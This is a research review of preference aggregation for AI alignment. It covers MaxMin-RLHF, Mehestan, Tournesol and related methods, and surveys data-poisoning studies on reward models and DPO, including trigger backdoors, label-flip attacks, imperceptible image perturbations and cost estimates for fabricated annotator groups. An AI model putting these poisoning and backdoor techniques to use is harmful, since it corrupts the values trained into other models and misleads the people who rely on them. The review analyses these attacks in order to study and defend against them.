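A dishonest voter could try to interfere with the corrections by giving scores that make everyone else appear to use the scale wrongly. Mehestan therefore limits each person's influence on these steps too, using a *clipped mean* that pulls extreme values towards the regularised median before averaging. It clips less as the number of voters grows, and with enough voters it returns the ordinary mean. For ratings between −10 and 10, the proof guarantees this once there are $80/L$ raters, which is 256 if $L$ is 0.3125. CoVal has seventeen raters per shared criterion, so $L$ would have to be about 4.7, nearly a quarter of the scale, for the guarantee to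 hold.

The same trade-off affects the algorithm as a whole. If everyone has the same underlying preferences and enough people score each item, Mehestan recovers those preferences, but a smaller $L$ requires more scores. For the example with four items and $L=0.1$, the guarantee requires 1,280 scores per item, though far fewer may be enough in practice. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 items and found that a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. When they added attackers who scored every item, while honest voters scored about 8 per cent of them, the capped version withstood the attack better than the uncapped one. The attackers all submitted the same random scores, though, and a cleverer attack might do more damage. When scores were very sparse, a simpler method without the comparisons between people did better, because too few pairs of people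 had rated the same items.

Rescaling also has ethical consequences. Mehestan treats two people as holding the same views if their ratings follow the same pattern, even if one person's run from −1 to 1 and the other's from −10 to 10. This removes the advantage of exaggerating everything, but it also erases the difference between someone who cares a great deal about a question and someone who hardly cares.

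### Tournesol and the problem of many accounts

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a working platform that uses an adapted version of Mehestan. Tournesol recommends YouTube videos, and its contributors compare two videos at a time and say which one the platform should recommend more widely. By August 2023, more than 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of more than 27,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in about ten comparisons, few enough that a single contributor could decide many scores if the platform simply averaged them.

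Anyone can open an account on Tournesol, and a cap per account does little against somebody who opens a thousand, so Hoang and colleagues tie voting rights to trust. An email address from an institution that gives each employee or student one account, such as a university, gets a trust score of 0.8 out of 1. An ordinary Gmail address gets 0, but other contributors can vouch that its owner is a real person with only one active account. Trust decreases as it passes from one person to the next. Hoang and colleagues prove that the total trust created by one person's vouches, directly and through chains of further accounts, is at most four times that person's own trust, so someone with 0.8 can create at most 3.2 for fake accounts, however many they open.

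This security depends on knowing people or institutions that the platform already trusts. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that most people don't have the right kind of address. Those who also have no contacts on the platform may have nobody to vouch for them.

### The price for lone voices

Under the cap, the participant who thought of job adverts for men would have contributed 0.31 points instead of 10, and the criterion would probably not have reached the final four. The same would happen to a blind participant who was the only one to ask for descriptions of images. Allouah and colleagues' rule limits sincere and dishonest voters alike, because it depends on how many people gave a rating and not on their reasons. Even a group of three would contribute less than one point, which may be far too little if an answer would seriously harm them. By contrast, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*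 (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) tests vetoes that would let a minority block some options, using data that include ethical evaluations of AI.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by showing written-in criteria to other participants, as Polis does with statements. If fifteen more people read the blind participant's request for image descriptions, recognised it as a good idea and rated it 5, its regularised median would rise from 0.31 to 5. But if they were indifferent and rated it 0, the median would fall to 0, and the blind participant would have less influence than before the others were asked.

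## Training a language model for its least satisfied group

A cap on each person's influence protects against individual fake respondents, but it doesn't help a real minority whose members agree with each other and are outnumbered. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for that case, which sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model for whichever group currently scores it lowest. This applies maximin to groups instead of individuals, so one odd annotator can no longer decide the result. But the method infers the groups from the annotations, so fake annotators can create a group of their own.

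### Why one reward model follows the larger group

Let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers one answer to another, and $\eta_u$ the group's share of the annotations. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the usual fitting step, given unlimited data, recovers

$$p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u,$$

an average weighted by group size. If 80 per cent of annotators belong to a group that prefers an answer nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent prefer it one time in ten, the fitted probability is 0.74. That is 0.16 away from the larger group's view and 0.64 away from the smaller group's.

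They turn this into a lower bound on how far the single reward model's parameters $\phi$ must lie from the parameters $\phi_u$ that would suit group $u$:

$$\|\phi-\phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $D$ limits the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their preferences. The bound rises as the group shrinks, but only from 0.90 to 0.99 times its maximum as the group's share falls from 10 to 1 per cent. Shrinking an already small group therefore hardly changes the bound, because the group already has almost no weight in the average.

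A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward the group loses after training. The proof squares the first bound, but the published formula omits the square. Restoring it makes the guaranteed loss smaller, though still positive. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the problem to the same step and argues that fixes after deployment address only its effects.

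### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm called *expectation-maximisation* then alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, and it refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It stops when the assignments settle.

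The language model, or *policy*, $\pi$ is then trained towards

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The last term is a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed, and $\beta$ sets the price of changing them. In each round, the algorithm works out which group gives the current model the lowest average score and adjusts the model in that group's favour. Another group may be lowest in the next round.

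Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to continue film reviews. They simulated a majority of 80 per cent that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20 per cent that preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Because these two preferences hardly conflict, the test shows that the method takes the minority into account but doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means dissatisfying the other.

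The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In one setting, annotators who wanted answers a schoolchild could understand outnumbered those who wanted answers only a specialist could understand by ten to one. A single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72 per cent of the time and the minority's 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. When the groups were equal in size, expectation-maximisation assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds.

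The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's when judging on each group's behalf. The second figure in each cell is for the group outnumbered in the last column.

| Opposed preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / specialist | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
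| Concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because the MaxMin reward models also seem to have been trained on data from equal groups. Compared with that column, the worse-served group gains 1 to 6 points, which is less than the standard error of about 7 points for a win rate measured on 50 test prompts. One model can hardly be both friendly and unfriendly, so some of the gain may come from generally better answers.

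### Small groups are hard to learn

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with smaller minorities. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups fared about equally well only when the minority was at least about 20 per cent. This is because the upper bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies a hundredth of the data, its bound is ten times what the whole dataset would give. The algorithm then trains the language model to satisfy that group using an inaccurate estimate of its preferences.

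Their remedy is a layer that all the reward models share. It learns common traits, such as a preference for correct answers, from everyone's comparisons, and each group's own data determine only how much weight the group gives to each trait. They tested it on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The table shows how well the trained model served the minority. With perfect knowledge of each group's wishes, the scores would have been 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

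| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, the shared layer helps most where the minority is smallest. On mathematics, it helps most with a 5 per cent minority and does slightly worse than MaxMin with a 20 per cent minority. It might also limit the influence of a fabricated group with bizarre preferences, because the group's reward model has to be a mixture of shared traits. But the group's own comparisons help to shape those traits, and the same constraint would hinder a sincere minority that cares about something nobody else values. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test either case.

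The shortage of data probably hurts real minorities more than fabricated ones. Real annotators often contradict themselves, but a program can answer thousands of comparisons consistently, so its "preferences" are easy to learn from few accounts.

### Whose score is the lowest

Comparisons show only differences in reward. A reward model that scores two answers at 2 and 1 predicts the same choices as one that scores them at 12 and 11, yet a group might count as the worst off under the first model and not under the second. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one group's scores are lower than everyone else's for every answer, that group largely determines the trained model. Which group this is can be an accident of how the reward models were fitted.

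They therefore normalise each reward before taking the minimum:

$$\tilde r_u(x,y)=r_u(x,y)-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

Substituting this into the training objective turns group $u$'s term into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$, where $\pi_u$ is the model that training would produce for group $u$ alone. Maximin training then minimises the model's largest distance from any group's ideal model. This is the midrange again, with language models in place of points on a scale. If every real group's ideal model gives a certain answer 90 per cent of the time and a fabricated group's gives it 10 per cent of the time, the maximin model gives it 50 per cent of the time, whatever the sizes of the groups.

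Normalising doesn't remove the advantage of consistency. If one group picks an answer over another 70 per cent of the time, the fitted gap in reward is 0.85. If a second group does so 99 per cent of the time, the gap is 4.6, so it appears to suffer far more when it gets the answer it rejects, even if its members don't care more. Real annotators can exploit this too, and researchers have since proved that the method can reward misreporting.

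Wang and colleagues also show that the optimum is a weighted geometric mixture of the groups' ideal models, which a developer can compute without another round of reinforcement learning. In their tests, their method matched or beat MaxMin-RLHF with less computation.

### Four rules across countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares ways of combining group rewards in *federated* training, where each group keeps its raw data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center, and the model, Google's Gemma-2B, had to predict how people would answer. The server used the lowest score, the highest, the average, or an adaptive blend that gave more weight to groups the model had served badly so far.

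The differences were small. When the reward measured the distance between predicted and target answers, the worst-served country's distance was 0.06 under the minimum, the average and the blend, and 0.07 under the maximum. In one test in which the model ranked the answers, training on the minimum gave the worst-served country its lowest score, 0.44, compared with 0.45 under the blend and 0.47 under the average. The paper's text reports a much higher worst-group score for the blend in that test, but the figure it quotes is the average in the results table. The researchers acknowledge that countries may be easy to reconcile on these questions and call for tests with more adversarial or conflicting preferences.

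Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) got better results with their next version, in *APPA*. They tested three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on the Pew surveys and on a survey of American demographic groups. The blend improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 per cent over averaging. For predicting countries' answers, it had the highest average and the highest minimum with all three models. The minimum rule still scored higher in some tests. With the smallest model and the American data, its average score was 0.823 against the blend's 0.780, and in one ranking test its worst-group score was 0.294 against 0.285.

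The minimum rule often fails by its own standard, probably because it discards what every other group reports at each step. Some of that information would have helped the worst-off group too. Neither study measures resistance to manipulation, because all the groups were honest and the scores came from a program that predicts each group's survey answers.

### The price of a fabricated group

Suppose that of 1,000 annotators, 700 belong to one real group, 270 belong to another and 30 are fake. The table shows how each group scores three possible policies for a model.

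| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group, 70% | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Real group, 27% | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fabricated group, 3% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest score without the fakes | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Lowest score with the fakes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean with the fakes | 6.41 | 5.82 | 3.21 |

Without the fakes, maximin picks B, a good compromise. With them, it picks C, which is the worst policy for the larger real group and ties for worst for the smaller one. The mean picks A in both cases. The fakes don't change that result, but neither do the preferences of the real 27 per cent, who would have gained 3 points from B while the majority lost 2.

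A language model can also vary its answers, which reduces the loss. If it could mix B and C, under maximin it would follow B 54 per cent of the time and C 46 per cent. Every group would then average 4.6, so the real groups would lose 1.4 points instead of 3.

An attacker here needs far fewer fakes to create a group than to take one over. Thirty are enough under maximin, but only because the algorithm gives them their own reward model, and whether it does so depends on how many groups the developer asked for. If the algorithm put all the fakes into the group of 270 instead, they would have to outnumber its real members before C won. Under the mean, an attacker would need 351 fakes to make C win.

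If the developer asks for two groups, the fakes have to displace a real division. That can be easy, because the algorithm favours the split that best explains the answers, and a few people who disagree about everything can affect this more than many who disagree about a little. Suppose the two real groups hold opposite views on a tenth of the questions and agree on the rest, and each annotator follows the group's view 90 per cent of the time. The fakes are equally consistent, but they oppose the real groups where those groups agree and side with the majority where they don't. By a rough calculation, about 20 fakes are enough to make separating them from all the real annotators the better split. The 270 then lose their own reward model, and their preferences are averaged with the majority's.

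Using many groups causes the opposite problem. The published algorithm sets no minimum group size, so an extra reward model can be fitted to a handful of eccentric or careless annotators. As the number of groups approaches the number of annotators, the rule reverts to maximin over individuals.

The penalty for leaving the starting model offers some protection, but it applies to good and bad changes alike. Suppose training starts from a model that follows A. Moving to B without the fakes raises the lowest score from 3 to 6, and moving to C with the fakes raises it from 0 to 3. Both gains are 3 points, so if the two moves are equally far from the starting model, any penalty large enough to stop the harmful move to C also stops the beneficial move to B.

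At low values of $\beta$, the penalty hardly restrains a determined group. In the theoretical optimum for one group, a difference of one unit of reward multiplies the relative odds of two answers by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 485 million at $\beta=0.05$, the value that Srewa and colleagues used in 2025, though real training would stop long before that point. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* leaves the model unchanged and applies maximin only when choosing an answer, which sets a firmer limit. The system draws $K$ answers from the model and picks the one with the highest minimum reward across groups. No answer can become more than $K$ times as likely as before, so a fabricated group cannot extract something the model would almost never write.

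### Repairs and whom they exclude

The simplest fix is a minimum group size. With 970 honest annotators, a floor of 5 per cent raises the number of fake annotators needed to form a new group to 52, and a floor of 20 per cent raises it to 243. Annotators in smaller groups would join the nearest large one. But a sincere group of 30 would disappear along with the fabricated one, and its members would then be represented by an average, which is the problem MaxMin-RLHF was designed to solve.

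A developer could instead fix the groups in advance, by country or religion for example, and ask annotators which they belong to. An attacker would then have to take over a listed group rather than invent one. In the example, that would raise the number of fake annotators needed from 30 to 271. If the list included a real group of 30, though, the number would fall back to around 30, so the groups that most need protection are also the easiest to take over. Bogus survey respondents already claim some minority identities far more often than honest respondents do, even though they aren't trying to sway the result.

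Declared groups also leave out people whose shared values don't match any category on the list, and people who don't want to disclose their religion or sexuality. A longer list helps only up to a point. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that estimates for finer groups rest on fewer respondents, and that people with the same label can differ widely. However, researchers can recruit extra members of a small declared group, which they cannot do for a group they have yet to discover.

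Once groups are declared, a developer need not give everyone the same model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a system that adapts its answers to the groups a user belongs to, even when those groups overlap. It guarantees every group a certain fraction of the satisfaction that the best single policy for that group would provide. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of that satisfaction, compared with 78 per cent under a method that ignores groups. Fake respondents in one group would mainly harm people who share a group with them. But the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so a smallest group of 3 per cent requires ten times as many comparisons as one of 30 per cent.

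In the example, blending the mean and the minimum keeps C out. If the minimum has a weight of between 17 and 52 per cent and the mean has the rest, the blend picks B without the fakes but A with them. The fakes give both A and B a zero, so the two tie on the minimum and only the mean separates them. The attackers don't get C, but they deprive the real minority of its compromise, B, which may be all that somebody hostile to the minority wanted.

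The adaptive blend in *APPA* has a different weakness. It gives each group a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h)/0.1}$, where $h$ is a running average of the group's past scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights never reach zero, but they can come close. If eight real groups each average 0.85 and a fabricated one averages 0.2, the fabricated group gets about 99 per cent of the weight. In a federated system, whoever controls a group's computer might report low scores for everything except the answers they want, and the server never receives the raw data that would expose this.

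*Vision Paper* (2026), on decentralised training, illustrates the underlying difficulty with an example in which a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads misinformation about them can push the model in exactly the same direction. In one proposed safeguard, a small set of trusted participants defines a safe range, and the server discards contributions that are too far from it. This makes attacks harder, but the community loses its influence unless the trusted participants include someone who agrees with it.

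### Evidence from image classifiers

No published experiment appears to have tested MaxMin-RLHF, or any of the successors described here, against a fabricated group. The arithmetic above follows from the rules, but nobody has measured how many fake annotators an attack would take in practice, or whether reward models trained on messy data would separate them from real ones so neatly.

The nearest direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Like Oil and Water*, which shares an author with *MaxMin-RLHF*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that guess which training images belong to neglected groups and give those images more weight. GEORGE sorts images into clusters and trains for the worst-served cluster. Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first model got wrong. The attackers added mislabelled images containing a trigger pattern, so that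 the finished classifier would make mistakes whenever the pattern appeared. These images made up 1 per cent of the training data.

The methods marked at least 98 per cent of the poisoned images as belonging to a neglected group, and a slightly smaller share of the images from the real smallest group. With GEORGE, the attack succeeded on 0.4 per cent of test images when the researchers removed the poisoned images from the set to be emphasised, and on 15.8 per cent when they left them in. With Just Train Twice on photographs of faces, the success rate rose from 0.3 to 97.7 per cent. Having GEORGE set the number of clusters automatically did not help, because it still grouped the poisoned images with the real minority.

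These percentages do not carry over to preference data, because values, unlike image labels, have no right answers. The difficulty of telling rare examples from false ones probably does carry over, and it also affects defences. A filter that removes unusual training images stopped the attack on the face classifier almost completely, but it also deleted most photographs of blond men, the smallest group. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 40.5 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent when the researchers exempted that group from deletion. When they combined the filter with the methods that protect neglected groups, strict settings left too few minority images for those methods to help, and lenient settings left enough poisoned images for them to amplify.

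## Experiments with poisoned preference data

Researchers have also studied *data poisoning*, the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data, using preference comparisons instead of image classifiers, which are only a stand-in for language models trained on people's choices. These experiments pool everyone's comparisons into one model, so they test the mean-style rule directly, but any effect on egalitarian rules has to be inferred.

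Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who joins as an annotator, for example through MTurk or Prolific, and reverses a limited number of preference labels to raise or lower the score of a chosen outcome. They tested attacks on simulated robots, Atari games, a recommendation dataset and safety training for the language model LLaMA-7B. Success varied widely between settings, but many attacks succeeded almost every time with 1 to 10 per cent of the labels reversed. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-7B, 0.3 per cent was enough. Defences designed for other kinds of poisoning gave little protection, and none for LLaMA-7B.

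Many developers now skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a fixed starting model. Like fitting a reward model, DPO is mean-style. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons could plant a *backdoor* through DPO, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger.

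### Random errors

Suppose annotators prefer one answer with probability $p$, and random errors reverse a share $\rho$ of the labels. The data then show a preference of

$$(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,(1-p).$$

Random errors in 10 per cent of labels shrink a 70 per cent preference to 66 per cent, and errors in 30 per cent shrink it to 58 per cent. The fitted gap in score falls from 0.85 to 0.66 and 0.32 respectively. Given enough comparisons, random errors weaken preferences without reversing them until they affect half the labels.

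Experiments show the same gradual decline. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. The model won 45.9 per cent of the time against the same model trained on clean labels when 10 per cent of labels were flipped, and 34.5 per cent when 30 per cent were flipped. A variant that weights comparisons by their estimated reliability won 53 to 55 per cent of the time at every noise level. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators also got gradually worse as more labels were randomly flipped.

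Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly across comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested errors that were more likely on some comparisons than on others. Ordinary DPO got worse quickly as these errors became more common, while methods built to tolerate noise did somewhat better. Uneven errors can all push the model in one direction, which makes them more like an attack.

A defence against random noise does not necessarily stop an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists earlier defences for models trained on a fixed dataset, which address random noise or a change in the kind of data. The only defence it lists against an attacker is for models that collect feedback during training.

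### False labels about harm

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested false labels that all erred in the same direction. In their method, a model with half a billion parameters learns from human comparisons and then labels many more pairs, and a seven-billion-parameter model trains on those pairs. Some of the comparisons they gave the small model marked the harmful answer as the better one.

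The table shows the percentage of harmlessness test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the large model's answer higher after preference training than before.

| Share of harmful labels | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's labels count equally | 70.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 62.2 |
| Labels weighted by the small model's confidence | 69.3 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 65.1 |

Scores in both rows fall at every step. Weighting by confidence reduced the decline, though it cannot help where false labels have made the small model confidently wrong. The results start at 5 per cent, so they don't show how much damage the first false labels did. In the researchers' other tests, scores typically varied by one to five points between parts of the test set, so the overall fall is better established than the fall at any single step.

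The honest comparisons in this test were about helpfulness and the false ones were about harm, so few honest labels contradicted the false ones. A 20 per cent share of false labels therefore has much more effect here than it would if spread over a well-covered subject. Honest data that neglect a subject can have a similar effect. When Afzali and colleagues cut harmlessness comparisons from half to a fifth of the small model's honest training data, the equal-weight method's harmlessness score fell from 57.1 to 52.2, slightly more than it fell when false labels rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

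### Valid labels and altered images

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker labels every comparison correctly, marking the better answer as preferred, but alters the images in ways people can hardly see. After training, the model gives wrong answers about a different, unaltered class of images. It might call Donald Trump Joe Biden, a red car blue or a red traffic light green.

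The researchers compared several kinds of corruption on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with two billion parameters. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Corruption | Trump as Biden (2% of data) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Reversed labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
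| Targeted changes to images, valid labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

With the same share of altered data, targeted changes nearly always worked on the traffic lights, while random changes did almost nothing. Reversing labels worked about as well, so the advantage of altering images is that the attack is harder to detect. An inspector who checked each label against its picture would find no mistake.

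A general test would not have revealed the problem either. After the traffic-light attack, the model's scores on two benchmarks of questions about images fell from 37.9 to 37.8 and from 57.6 to 56.9. It still recognised green lights 97 per cent of the time.

Jian and Yang's attacker needs access to the starting model's weights and the ability to supply images. An annotator who only chooses between two answers has neither. The questions in their experiment also have right answers, unlike questions of value, so a developer who thought to test the model on red traffic lights would notice the failure.

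### Why rarely covered prompts are cheap to move

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 honest comparisons, 200 of them about euthanasia, and annotators choose the cautious answer in 160 of those 200. An attacker can reverse that majority by adding 121 comparisons that favour the other answer. The added comparisons make up 38 per cent of those on euthanasia but only 0.12 per cent of the whole dataset. If every topic had an 80 per cent majority and the attacker spread the 121 comparisons across all of them, the overall majority would fall only to 79.9 per cent.

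In general, if a share $p$ of $m$ honest comparisons on a topic favour one answer, the attacker must add just over $(2p-1)m$ comparisons to reverse the majority, or change half as many if they can flip existing labels. The 99,800 comparisons on other topics don't affect this number, but they dominate any average measure of quality, so a model that got every honest comparison on euthanasia wrong would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy.

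Real models don't keep a separate tally for each topic. They generalise, so honest comparisons about end-of-life care may protect the answers on euthanasia, and false ones on euthanasia may spread to end-of-life care. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, allow for this in a simplified version of DPO, where the model's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that an attacker who wants to impose an exact target must flip at least

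$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

labels. Here $g$ is the slope of the honest training loss at the target. It measures how strongly the honest comparisons, together with the penalty for leaving the starting model, would pull the model back. One flipped label changes that pull by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant in the DPO formula. If honest data hardly touch a subject, they pull back weakly and the minimum is low. It is only a minimum, though, and some targets need many more flips or are out of reach altogether.

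A successful attack in an experiment may use more false labels than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) analyses an annotator who can only change labels. Because a reward model represents each answer with a limited number of features, many different sets of labels can produce the same model, some with fewer false labels than others. The number of false labels can be reduced most when the dataset is large relative to the number of features. Defenders therefore cannot assume that the share of false labels in a published attack is the smallest share that is dangerous.

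### Share or number

Collecting more honest data protects against a fixed number of false items only if the new data covers the cases those items target. This explains a result from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and partner universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

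The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

In the formula above, a backdoor has $m=0$ because honest documents don't contain the trigger, so however many there are, they never contradict what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. On a question that annotators regularly answer, $m$ grows with the dataset, so an attacker needs twice as many false comparisons when there is twice as much honest data. The euthanasia example lies between these cases. Another 100,000 comparisons about cooking would halve the attacker's share of the data to 0.06 per cent, but the attacker would still need 121 false comparisons.

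The units also differ, because one person can publish 250 web pages, but a value survey counts respondents. The experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI each had about a thousand participants, so 250 additional fake participants would have made up a fifth of the enlarged sample. Someone who attacks a value survey usually wants to change the model's ordinary answers, which a backdoor is designed to leave unchanged.

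Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports such a test, using a larger dose of poison, 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. On one set of prompts, a backdoor in a model with four billion parameters worked 16.2 per cent of the time before DPO and 16.4 per cent after it. Further reinforcement learning reduced this to 12.5 per cent. Results varied greatly between training runs, and another type of poisoned text had almost no effect at any stage. Training on clean preferences therefore did not remove the first backdoor, though it usually failed even before that training.

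Theory suggests that the success of an attack on preference data depends on the share of comparisons that are poisoned, but the support for this is weaker than some later work implies. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who adds comparisons to impose a complete pattern of behaviour on a model. It proves that a number proportional to the honest data is sufficient. Yang and colleagues cite this as showing that the attacker needs that many, which doesn't follow from an upper bound. The paper's lower bound for DPO falls as honest data grow, and eventually becomes too low to rule out even the smallest attack. These results also concern a model's whole behaviour, so they don't establish how many comparisons it takes to change its behaviour on one topic.

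### Comparing one reward model with several

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe ordinary preference training as an implicit vote, close to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. The poisoning experiments show how a minority of false votes can win under that rule. The experiments do not test MaxMin-RLHF, so the figures of 0.3 and 2 per cent cannot be used as estimates for it.

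Thin coverage remains a problem, and dividing annotators into groups makes it worse. If a minority supplies 20 of the 200 comparisons on euthanasia and splits 16 to 4, an attacker whose accounts the algorithm places in that group needs 13 false comparisons to reverse the majority, instead of 121. Under maximin, that group's reward model may then decide the result. The effect that Kusaka and colleagues describe partly offsets this, because a small group's data offer fewer ways to reach the same reward model. Random errors could also do more harm under maximin, since a group that answers inconsistently appears to suffer less and may lose its priority even without an attack.

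Researchers could compare the two approaches by training two copies of a model on comparisons from annotators whose groups they know, one with a single reward model and one with MaxMin-RLHF. Both would receive the same false comparisons, making up zero to 20 per cent of the data. At each share, the researchers would test random errors, false labels on one topic spread over many accounts, and the same labels concentrated in a few consistent accounts. The concentrated version should hurt MaxMin-RLHF most, since it could give those accounts their own reward model. Repeating the test with twice as much honest data would separate the effect of the false comparisons' share from the effect of their number.

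The researchers would need to grade the results with reward models fitted to each real group's clean labels, because otherwise the fake accounts' labels would influence the grading. They should report the worst-served real group's score and the answers on the attacked topic alongside the average. They could then replace the fake accounts with an equally small group of sincere annotators whose views lie just as far from everyone else's, and measure how much the same defences harm that group.

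## Annotators who exaggerate, and the median as a remedy

The attackers in the poisoning experiments wanted to plant a particular behaviour in a model. An ordinary annotator may give false answers just to get a model that suits them better. Someone who slightly prefers detailed answers can pick the more detailed one every time, and the fitting step will then estimate that they have a strong preference for detail.

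An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no respondent can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues apply this standard to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their model, every answer has known features, such as detail or warmth, and an annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of those features. A dishonest annotator chooses a false set of weights and judges every comparison as a person with those weights would. This definition of misreporting therefore doesn't cover an annotator who reverses a few well-chosen labels.

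### Lies that pay

Suppose a developer must choose between answer A, with 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, and answer B, with 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The table shows the rewards for three annotators, and for one of them when she lies.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who wants only detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ana, pretending to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ben, who wants only warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
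| Cara, who wants both equally | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben are the only annotators and the method maximises average reward, A wins when both report honestly, with a total of 1 against B's 0.75. Ana's lie cuts A's total to 0.5, so B wins. If Ana and Cara are the only annotators and the developer uses MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for whoever scores lowest, A also wins when both report honestly, because its lowest score is 0.5 and B's is 0.375. Ana's lie makes her look like the worst-off person and lowers A's minimum to 0, so B wins. In both cases, her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

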